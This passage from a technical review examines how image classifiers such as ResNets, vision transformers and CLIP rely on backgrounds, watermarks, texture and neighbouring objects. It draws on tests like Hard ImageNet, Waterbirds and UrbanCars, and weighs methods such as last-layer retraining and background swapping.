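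With weak noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise grew stronger, RFS rose for transformers and stayed about the same for ResNets. Transformers also did well when the researchers replaced the whole background with grey.

The ViTs, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had a much higher RFS than the DeiTs, which share their basic design but were trained only on ImageNet-1k, with heavy augmentation. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the augmentation caused the difference. *Corner Cases* offers some support, since the strongly augmented ResNet-50 there also lost more on random backgrounds. The ViTs' larger training set could equally be the reason. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because the largest DeiT and the largest ViT score 99.7% and 99.6% on the intact images.

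Models with contrastive training, in which a network learns to match related inputs and tell unrelated ones apart, generally had a lower RFS. The study tested two contrastive methods, CLIP and SimCLR. SimCLR is self-supervised and matches altered views of the same photograph. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network, had the lowest RFS, and the size of the alterations made little difference. These ResNets and SimCLR also lost the most accuracy when the background was turned grey.

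The SimCLR and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were also less accurate on intact images, at 93.9% and 93.8%, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary version. Across these three networks, lower accuracy goes with a lower RFS, but the training method also differs, so accuracy may not be the cause.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ten easily distinguished classes may not be representative. Results also depended heavily on the class. Many networks were more sensitive to noise around ships and birds than to noise on them, and heat maps highlighted water and twigs.

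Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the noise test to all 1,000 classes and 42 models. They again found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to the surroundings, and that CLIP transformers classifying from class names alone were highly sensitive. Unlike in the RIVAL10 test, transformers were more sensitive than convolutional networks overall. RIVAL10 defines the object region by outlining whole objects, while Singla and colleagues used the areas that activate particular features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which human raters had sorted into parts of the object and surrounding cues.

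Models with the same accuracy on intact images could differ greatly in accuracy when noise covered everything except the object's essential features. ImageNet accuracy therefore poorly predicts how much a particular model depends on the rest of the image.

### Classes with strong surrounding cues

For 15 ImageNet classes, including ski, snorkel, seat belt, hockey puck and the space bar of a keyboard, human raters judged that all five of the features most important to that ResNet-50 belonged to the surroundings. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected outlines of the objects in these classes and tested networks with the objects removed. Five annotators outlined the objects in each validation image, and the researchers covered every instance separately. This makes it less likely that part of an object remains visible than in tests that rely on ImageNet's own bounding boxes.

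A small DeiT choosing among all 1,000 classes still gave the original label for more than half of the images without the object. The next table shows results with a linear head that chooses among only the 15 classes, where random guessing would be about 7% accurate.

| | DeiT-Small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object's outline filled with grey | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Object's box filled with grey | 80.5% | 69.4% |
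| Object's box filled with nearby background | 81.2% | 67.4% |
| RFS, weaker noise | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| RFS, stronger noise | −0.35 | −0.27 |

ResNet-50 and DeiT are about the same size. DeiT is 2.5 points more accurate with the object present and 13.8 points more accurate when nearby background fills the object's box, so most of its advantage on these classes could come from using the surroundings better. Outlines again raise accuracy, by 6.6 points for ResNet-50 and 3.7 for DeiT, but they don't account for most of the accuracy.

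RFS is negative for both networks, so noise on the surroundings does more harm than noise on the object. This is stronger evidence of background reliance than the background-only scores alone, because the object is still in the image. A skier on snow is good evidence for the label "ski" even if the network can't detect the skis. The objects are also small and often off-centre, so they contain less information for the network to use and for noise to corrupt.

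These classes were chosen for their strong cues, so results on them are weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole. But they show that a model can reach high accuracy on a class while making limited use of the object. *SpurLens* (2025) found a similar problem in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. It tested them on objects from Hard ImageNet and other collections, and all of them recognised the objects less often when the usual surrounding cues were absent, by amounts that varied with the model and the class.

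### Masking the background at inference

If the background misleads a network, hiding it at test time should improve the network's accuracy, and the improvement should be smaller for a network that relies less on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this without retraining the classifier. A separate program divides the image into objects. For each object, the method turns the rest of the picture grey, crops to the object and enlarges it. It then picks one crop and uses the classifier's answer for it.

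They applied it to two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 and one with the much larger ViT-L/14, and tested them on Mixed-Rand, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds pastes land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. UrbanCars pastes city and country cars onto city and country backgrounds and adds a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and surroundings where the model does worst.

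| Test | CLIP model | No mask | Mask | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Rand | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 4.5 | 24% |
| Mixed-Rand | ViT-L/14 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 3.3 | 41% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 92.5% | 19.6 | 72% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 83.6% | 96.0% | 12.4 | 76% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 100% | 35.2 | 100% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-L/14 | 87.2% | 100% | 12.8 | 100% |

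In percentage points, the larger model gains less on all three tests. But it makes fewer mistakes before masking, and masking the background removes at least as large a share of them. On the probit scale, ViT-L/14 gains 0.27 on Mixed-Rand and 0.77 on Waterbirds, while ResNet-50 gains 0.18 and 0.83. UrbanCars has no finite probit gain because both models reach 100%. So there is no consistent sign that the background affects the larger model's evidence less. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in architecture as well as size.

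The masked scores depend on knowing the true label, because the method picks the crop for which the classifier gives that label the highest probability. No one could do this in practice, and Rubinstein and colleagues present it as a way to test the masks. On Waterbirds, this selection probably doesn't inflate the results much, since hand-made masks of the birds give ViT-L/14 an even higher score, 96.7%.

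They also tried a method that needs no label, choosing the crop on which five CLIP models were most certain. With this method, ViT-L/14 improved from 83.6% to 86.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.2% to 95.2% on UrbanCars, but fell from 91.9% to 88.6% on Mixed-Rand. In a cluttered picture, the most confidently classified crop may show the wrong object.

Cropping also enlarges the object, and *ImageNet-Hard* found that well-chosen zooming improves accuracy considerably even on images that contain only the object or only the background. Some of the gain from masking may therefore come from enlarging the bird or car. Applying the same crops to the same images with the background left visible would show how much.

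## Whether texture, object size or other cues take the background's place

A network can have a small background gap without recognising objects the way people do. A cut-out duck has the same feather texture, size and rough edge in Mixed-Same as in Mixed-Rand, so a network that relies on texture instead of shape can score equally well on both.

### Texture scores of networks with known background gaps

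Pinto and colleagues also tested their 13 networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. The score is the share of images that a network classifies by shape. ConvNeXt-B, whose background gap of 3.5 points is among the smallest, classifies only 30.6% by shape. ViT-L/16 has a gap of 4.0 points and classifies 47.2% by shape.

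The 13 networks show no sign that texture takes the background's place. If it did, networks with small gaps should have the lowest shape scores, but the rank correlation between gap and shape score is −0.01. A sample this small could hide a moderate correlation, but comparisons within families also show no shift toward texture. In all four families, the largest network has a higher shape score than the smallest: 37.2% against 31.1% for BiT, 37.0% against 30.6% for ConvNeXt, 47.2% against 30.8% for ViT and 30.1% against 27.0% for Swin.

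In the digit-and-photograph test, nearly all of these networks used only the easier cue, the digit, whatever their size. ViT-L/16 also made some use of the photograph. It scored 52.8% with the digit randomised, compared with 48% to 49% for the others, and lost 4.3 points with the photograph randomised. If training removes an easy background cue, a network might likewise switch to the next easiest cue, which may not be the object's shape.

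A low shape score doesn't prove that a network relied on texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks name the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%, even when they can choose only among the test's own classes. About half of the answers match neither. People struggle with these images too, especially with the textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, human raters reached 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

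Kim and colleagues built an image set that presents shape and texture in separate images, and they scored networks by how high the right label ranked among all classes. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score higher on both shape and texture. The same was true of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. These networks seem to use both cues more strongly rather than switch from one to the other. But like background-only accuracy, the test measures how well a network can use a cue on its own, which may differ from how much it relies on that cue when others are present. A network that can name a strawberry from a patch of its surface may still go by shape when it sees the whole fruit.

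Texture may not be the main cue either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour instead of putting them in conflict. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, perhaps the outline of the bill in the case of a duck. They also found that modern training or designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers can greatly reduce this dependence.

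### Object size and cut edges

Object size is another possible substitute for the background, but a weak one. Xiao and colleagues use it to explain why networks trained on cut-outs and on Mixed-Rand scored roughly 23% and 15% on backgrounds alone. A network trained on backgrounds scored 50%, so size, at least when inferred from the filled patch where the object was, carries too little information to replace the background by itself.

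Even the 23% may overstate how much information object size provides. The network trained on cut-outs scores 47.6% on Mixed-Same and 35.9% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.8 points, although its training images had no whole backgrounds. Its probit gap is 0.30, more than half the 0.55 of a network trained on unaltered photographs. The researchers hand-checked only the test cut-outs, so many training cut-outs probably still had slivers of grass or water around the object, and the network could have learned about backgrounds from those.

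The cut edge might also help by marking where the object is, and a network trained on pasted images could come to depend on it. The network trained on Mixed-Rand is less than two percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs than on new Mixed-Rand images, so it gains very little from seeing the object undamaged and in its own scene. This may be because it depends on the edge, which ordinary photographs lack, or because the cut-outs were good enough that little of the object was missing.

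### The watermark test

Background swaps can also miss cues that lie on top of the object. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often naming a carton factory. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an older network, VGG16, that used these characters to recognise cartons. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that the problem was widespread among the networks of the time. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

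The researchers overlaid a half-transparent line of Chinese characters on every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, equal to 20 more of the 50 carton images. Larger networks and those with more pretraining generally lost less accuracy. A supervised ViT-L/16 lost 6.2 points and a CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 4.4, compared with an average of 10.7 across all the models.

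Most of this lost accuracy probably has little to do with cartons. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points, far less than the 26.7 points of accuracy it lost, and the CLIP model's rose by only 0.01. The characters also cover part of the object and may confuse a network in other ways. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that an Arabic watermark cost ResNet-50 7.8 points while raising its carton accuracy by only 4 points.

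The gain on carton images is therefore the better sign that a model relies on the watermark. The CLIP model gained 12 points, or 6 images, so training on hundreds of millions of images had not removed this reliance. Carton photographs in LAION, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, also have watermarks.

### When training removes one cue

According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), removing a known shortcut can lead a network to rely on others. Li and colleagues had already tested this by retraining the final layer of a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and altered images. In the table, the texture drop is the accuracy lost on images repainted by style transfer, which changes textures but keeps outlines. All figures are in percentage points.

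| What the added training images alter | Background gap | Watermark drop | Carton gain | Texture drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 |
| Background | 4.7 | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 |
| Texture | 5.7 | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 |
| Watermark | 5.3 | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 |
| All three, with separate final layers | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 |

Altering backgrounds narrowed the gap by half a point and raised the carton gain by 6 points, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that one shortcut grows when another shrinks. That effect is hardly visible in these numbers. Half a point is about 21 of ImageNet-9's 4,050 images, and 6 points is 3 of the 50 carton images. The watermark and texture drops, which come from all 50,000 validation images, both shrank slightly. The effect does have a plausible mechanism, because a program that cuts out a carton also keeps the watermark lying over it.

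The last row shows Li and colleagues' own method, which trains one final layer for each kind of altered image and another for ordinary images, then weights the layers' outputs according to the kind of image it detects. All four measures improved, so reducing one weakness doesn't have to make another worse.

Training a whole ResNet-50 on repainted images had a much larger effect. Its texture drop shrank from 69.0 to 4.3 points, while its background gap grew from 5.5 to 7.8 points. However, its ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 76.1% to 60.2%, and a less accurate network can have a larger gap without using the background more.

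The evidence from UrbanCars is stronger because the researchers controlled both the scene and a neighbouring object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each matched the car in 95% of training images. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 15 points of accuracy when only the scene didn't match the car, 11 when only the object didn't and 69 when neither did. Four training methods that corrected for the scene alone reduced the loss with a mismatched scene, but the loss with a mismatched object grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. When the same methods corrected for both cues, both losses shrank.

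*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that the second loss can grow even if the network gives the neighbour no extra weight, so what looks like replacement may not be. Suppose a city car supplies 1 unit of evidence for "city car", a street supplies 2 and a hydrant 1.5, while a field counts 2 against it and a cow 1.5. A city car on a street beside a cow gets 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the network is right. If training removes the effect of the scene, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network is wrong. The cow counts as much as before, but the street no longer outweighs it. The hardest case, a city car in a field beside a cow, improves from −2.5 to −0.5.

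Alavi found the predicted pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as the second cue. Training a ResNet-50 on randomised backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds for which only the watermark was wrong from 97.3% to 93.5%. A switch to relying on the watermark would also lower accuracy on these birds, so this result can't separate the explanations.

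Another of Alavi's experiments used pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues. Alavi measured how much each cue affected the network's score for each image, and used this to predict how accuracy would change once training removed the cue. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes, so losing the cue's contribution to the score explains much of the lost accuracy in this experiment.

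To show that a second cue replaces the first, researchers would have to measure the second cue's effect with the first removed. They could put city cars on a plain background, swap the hydrant for a cow, and compare how much the swap changes the network's scores before and after training it to rely less on the scene. In the example above, the swap changes the total by 3 units both times, so the two weaknesses are separate and the network had both from the start. If the change grew while the scene's effect shrank, the neighbouring object would be replacing the scene. The comparison needs scores rather than accuracy, because the same change in evidence causes fewer errors when accuracy is near 100%. *MiMu* (2025) still describes the interaction of several shortcuts as unknown, and no one seems to have run such a test on networks of different sizes.

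### Several cues across model sizes

Li and colleagues measured the same cues in transformers of three sizes, which allows a looser check. The table covers two kinds of pretraining, both followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet. MAE is self-supervised and trains the model to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, while SWAG uses 3.6 billion images from Instagram.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Background gap | Watermark drop | Texture drop |
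|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 83.7% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 65.2 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 86.0% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 62.5 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 86.9% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 62.3 |
| SWAG, ViT-B | 85.3% | 4.4 | 5.4 | 67.0 |
| SWAG, ViT-L | 88.1% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 63.5 |
| SWAG, ViT-H | 88.5% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 62.2 |

All three losses shrink from ViT-B to ViT-L in both series and change little beyond that. There is no sign here that larger networks replace background cues with texture or watermarks. Better object recognition alone could shrink all three losses, so the table doesn't show that the networks use any of these cues less. How a network is adapted after pretraining matters more than its size. SWAG's ViT-B has a background gap of 10.4 points with a linear head instead of fine-tuning.

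Reliance on neighbouring objects may follow a different pattern. These objects lie outside the labelled object, so relying on them is also background reliance, and ImageNet-9 moves them along with the rest of the scene. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) used UrbanCars to separate neighbouring objects from the rest of the background in 194 CLIP-like models that classify from class names alone. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy.

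| Images | Model size | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and neighbour both match | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Wrong scene | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Wrong neighbour | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models tend to classify cars more accurately. This trend is almost as consistent when the scene is wrong as when the surroundings match, but much less consistent when the neighbouring object is wrong. That would fit a partial shift from relying on scenes to relying on neighbouring objects. The evidence is weak, because a correlation shows how consistent a gain is, not how large, and the models also differ in design and training data.

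Comparisons that change only the model's size are also hard to interpret. Across 26 of them, ImageNet accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points with size while worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by an average of 4.2, but worst-group accuracy rose in 12 cases and fell in 13. For one SigLIP 2 model, it fell from 82.4% at the base size to 34.4% at the large size. The wording of the classes may cause some of these swings. The models choose between descriptions such as "sedan" and "pickup", and a model that tends to choose one of them will do badly on some group regardless of the background.

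More training data doesn't clearly reduce reliance on neighbours either. *Stranger Things* (2026) compares how well models recognise objects with and without their typical neighbours. The difference was 9.5 points for a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and 11.0 for an OpenCLIP model trained on about 2 billion. In Sarridis and colleagues' results, models trained on more data do better on cars beside a wrong neighbour, but they also do better when everything matches, so the difference between the two scores need not shrink.

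## Training experiments that vary data, model size or background correlation

Comparisons of published networks can't separate the effects of data, size and backgrounds, but researchers can retrain networks and change these separately.

### Why ImageNet training narrows the gap

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet has a background gap of 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for one trained only on the nine classes. The ImageNet network learned finer classes and saw more images, and Xiao and colleagues tested whether each difference explained the smaller gap.

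To test the effect of finer classes, they took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups and trained networks on the same images with 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 labels. With 144 labels, the gap was 13.3 points, 2.3 points smaller than with nine, but accuracy on unaltered photographs was also lower. Finer classes seem to make a network rely more on the object, but 2.3 points is only about a quarter of the difference between 14.3 and 6.0. The test may understate the effect, because ImageNet divides some groups into far more than 16 classes, including 116 for dogs.

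One experiment varied the size of the training set from a quarter of ImageNet-9's size to four times its size. With more data, accuracy rose on every version of the test, but the accuracy gap stayed almost the same. A constant gap at higher accuracy means that the probit gap grew, so there was no sign that the extra images made networks take less evidence from the background.

Two other networks from the study support a similar conclusion. The one trained on about four times as many images had a gap of 14.3 points, compared with 20.2 for the other, but its gap was no smaller on the probit scale (0.58 against 0.55).

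Xiao and colleagues suggest that the networks may need even more images of these classes to rely less on backgrounds, or that training on ImageNet's other classes reduces this reliance. The other classes could help by showing familiar backgrounds without the usual object, such as a lake with a boat and no duck. A network trained to label that picture "boat" can't rely on water as a sign of birds. No one seems to have tested this by adding the other 630 classes a few at a time.

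Adversarial training didn't shrink the gap as much as ImageNet training did. Only training on Mixed-Rand shrank it more, nearly removing it but lowering accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. It also raised accuracy by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from a wrong class.

### Waterbirds and the value of counterexamples

Mixed-Rand completely removes the link between object and background, while Waterbirds allows researchers to vary the strength of that link. Waterbirds images show landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds have a matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

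In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that varied the share of birds on matching backgrounds. They tested each network on the usual scenes and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training backgrounds | Tested on land and water scenes | Tested on grey |
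|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the same network and pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 35.4 points higher when 5% of the training birds had the wrong background than when none did. In the standard dataset, 5% is only 240 images.

All four networks recognise birds on a grey background about equally well. The network trained without counterexamples identifies at least 94% of each kind of bird when the background scenes are removed, so the scenes are the reason it gets only 38.4% on its worst group.

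The network trained on grey backgrounds couldn't have learned from Waterbirds that waterbirds appear with water, yet it scores only 75.2% on the scenes, about the same as the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds. Its accuracy may be low because the scenes are unfamiliar or because it learned the association from ImageNet. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore have causes other than the correlation in the Waterbirds training images.

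Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the two-cue model's assumption that evidence from the object and background is additive.

### Do larger models do worse?

Two studies of Waterbirds report seemingly conflicting effects of model size. Larger models made more errors on the worst group in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), but larger pretrained networks made fewer in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021).

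Sagawa and colleagues kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and computed up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, known as random features. They trained a simple classifier on these features, so a "larger" model here is one with more random features. They also reweighted the training images so that each of the four groups had the same total weight, which gave each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of an image of a landbird on land.

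The model with the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, had only 90 random features. Models large enough to classify every training image correctly had lower average error, but their worst-group error was at least 42.4%.

Their explanation is that large models can memorise exceptions. If, for example, the fixed features can identify 90% of the training birds by the bird itself, a model that relies on the bird has to memorise about 480 images, while one that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 exceptions. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, a large model will rely on the background. A small model can't memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, and these count so heavily that it has to learn a pattern that covers them, such as the shape of the bill.

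Simulations supported this account. With artificial data in which 90% of examples had a matching cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Balancing the groups or removing the misleading cue stopped larger models from doing worse. Discarding most of the common examples also helped on the real images. A large model trained on the remaining images, less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

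Pham and colleagues used ordinary training without reweighting and compared whole networks of different depths and widths. They write that pretrained ResNet-152 "decreases the worst-group error by approximately 18.39%" compared with ResNet-18. They don't say whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points, and they show the errors only in a graph.

The wording better fits a relative reduction, which would make the improvement smaller than 18 percentage points. Elsewhere, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.47% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, but they don't name the network. If that were ResNet-18's score, its error would be 60.5%, and the larger network would still misclassify 49.4% of the worst group if the reduction is relative, or 42.1% if it is in percentage points.

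Reweighting explains much of the disagreement. Without it, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature test without reweighting, and worst-group error fell as they added features, then levelled off at around 50%. So larger models did worse than small ones only when reweighting had helped the small ones.

The studies also increased model size in different ways. Adding random features to a fixed ResNet-18 gives the classifier no new information about the bird, whereas a pretrained ResNet-152 has learned more from ImageNet than a ResNet-18 and may recognise bills and feathers better. Pham and colleagues' results support this explanation, because worst-group error didn't improve with size in their networks without pretraining. The benefit seems to come from what larger networks learn in pretraining, rather than from having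 more parameters for the new task.

Larger models can also do worse when their features aren't fixed. Sagawa and colleagues also trained whole ResNet-10 networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, with gender as the misleading cue. With reweighting, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for wide ones.

How researchers handle unequal classes also matters. In Waterbirds, for example, 77% of the training images show landbirds. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) tested pretrained models on four image and text benchmarks and found that larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. Two common balancing methods, showing the rarer class more often and giving its errors more weight, could lose their benefit as training continued. Sagawa and colleagues' account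 of memorisation would predict something similar.

Larger networks that score higher on wrong backgrounds may not use the background less. In the two-cue model, a wrong background counts against the right class, so accuracy becomes Φ(F − B). If B is 0.8 for two networks, and F is 1.0 for the smaller and 1.5 for the larger, the smaller network scores 57.9% on wrong backgrounds and the larger one 75.8%. The 18-point gain comes entirely from recognising the bird better.

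### Better features or better weighting

A network might do badly on mismatched backgrounds because it never learned to recognise the bird, or because its final layer gives the background too much weight. To separate these possibilities, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the final layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so any improvement had to come from information it already extracted.

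Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this method in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to compare ordinary training with group DRO, which trains a network to do well on the group on which it performs worst. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO before the final layer was retrained, and 91.1% and 90.0% afterwards. Group DRO had therefore improved how the final layer weighted features far more than it had improved the features themselves.

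Better models seem to have better features. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after their final layer was retrained, and the relation was roughly linear. Architecture and pretraining made a large difference, but good features didn't require stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Their best result came from a pretrained ConvNeXt, which reached 97% on Waterbirds after ordinary fine-tuning and final-layer retraining.

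This supports part of the claim that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds. They extract more useful information about the object, and a final layer trained on balanced data can use it. But the test doesn't measure how much weight the original final layer gave the background. It also doesn't measure whether more accurate models extract more information about the scene, though the background-only tests suggest that they do.

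In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied final-layer retraining to medical data and examined why it works. They concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves a model susceptible to misleading cues.

The network must also have learned to recognize the object. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks without pretraining on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks used only the digit and got every mismatched image in the worst group wrong. After their final layer was retrained, the networks could still classify the bottom picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but they did less well if it was a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of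 training images, the networks learned the cars and trucks well too.

### Linear structure in CLIP and SigLIP 2

Retraining the final layer works best if the network keeps information about the bird and the background separate. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested whether this is true of vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. They pasted objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 images, then compared each encoder's output for the combined image with the sum of its outputs for the object and the scene alone:

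S = cos(v_combined, v_object + v_scene).

Here v is the encoder's output vector, scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely two such vectors point in the same direction. An S of 1 means the combined output points in exactly the same direction as the sum. For encoders about the size of ViT-B/16, the average S was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised encoders and 0.66 for DINOv2. Larger encoders had almost the same scores.

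Zaazou and Thomas take the high scores as a sign that vision-language models still represent backgrounds strongly, which may explain the models' errors on unusual backgrounds. But the score doesn't measure how strongly a model represents the background. An encoder that ignored the scene would output v_object for the combined image, and S would be √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the outputs for the object and the scene. S would then be 0.71 for c = 0 and 0.89 for c = 0.6. Vision-language models tend to give all natural images fairly similar outputs, so a high c could account for part of their high score. DINOv2's low score isn't evidence that it ignores backgrounds either, since its gap on ImageNet-9 is larger than a supervised ViT-B's.

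Their training experiments give more direct evidence. They pasted each bird onto many random scenes and averaged an encoder's outputs with its weights fixed, which largely cancelled out the differences between scenes. They then trained the encoder to produce this average for the same bird on any new scene, froze it, and trained a linear head on Waterbirds. As a control, they trained another encoder on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/16 encoders.

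| Training | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control with the same images | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Averaged outputs | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With 100% matching backgrounds, the control achieves 70% of the full method's gain for CLIP and 78% for SigLIP 2. Most of the improvement could therefore come from training on birds against random backgrounds alone. Training towards the averaged outputs adds another 16 to 20 points.

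The full method also reduces the background's effect on the encoder itself. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far the average output for the same birds shifts when the background changes from land to water, relative to the spread among outputs. For CLIP, this measure fell from 30.4 to 2.2, compared with 9.8 for the control. A smaller accuracy gap could mean only that better bird recognition is hiding an unchanged background effect, but that can't explain this drop. The encoder also became worse at recognising scenes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants one model for both tasks.

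The choice of pretraining images made little difference without this extra training. Zaazou and Thomas compared CLIP models of the same size pretrained on four different collections. With a linear head and 100% matching backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was between 19.6% and 22.3% for all of them, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Recombining objects and backgrounds

Training on recombined images doesn't have to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, as training on Mixed-Rand did. ForAug improved ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy.

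To build ForAug, Nauen and colleagues cut each object out of its image and painted over the hole. They looked for backgrounds that don't suggest the object's class and discarded any that were at least 80% painted. ForAug recombines objects and backgrounds throughout training, so a duck can appear on a lawn in one pass and on a street in the next, whereas Mixed-Rand gives each duck a single random background. ForAug's extra variety may explain why it helps on ordinary photographs, especially for a transformer that otherwise gets only basic augmentation. Preparing the objects and backgrounds takes about twice as much compute as training one ViT-B, but they can be reused.

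Roder and Schweighofer (2026) showed in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that a similar method, AutoBackSwap, needs few hand-made outlines. One person spent just over four hours marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. A small network learned from these to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest of the training set. Another network filled the holes left in the backgrounds, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on new combinations of birds and backgrounds.

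The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the standard 240 counterexamples and with none.

| Method | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Final layer retrained | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | More than 92.7% | 92.2% |

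Retraining the final layer works almost as well as AutoBackSwap when counterexamples are available, but it fails without them, whereas AutoBackSwap creates its own. When retraining fails, the network probably still recognises the birds, as Kirichenko and colleagues' test on grey backgrounds suggests, but nothing in the retraining data shows that the background is misleading.

Heavy augmentation, including blending images and altering their colours, made the network much worse without counterexamples. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that this augmentation strengthens reliance on backgrounds. The result is consistent with the larger losses of the strongly augmented ResNet-50 in *Corner Cases*.

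The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little for AutoBackSwap. Filling them with each image's average colour instead of using a trained network lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Outlines that left out parts of the bird did much more harm than outlines that included some background.

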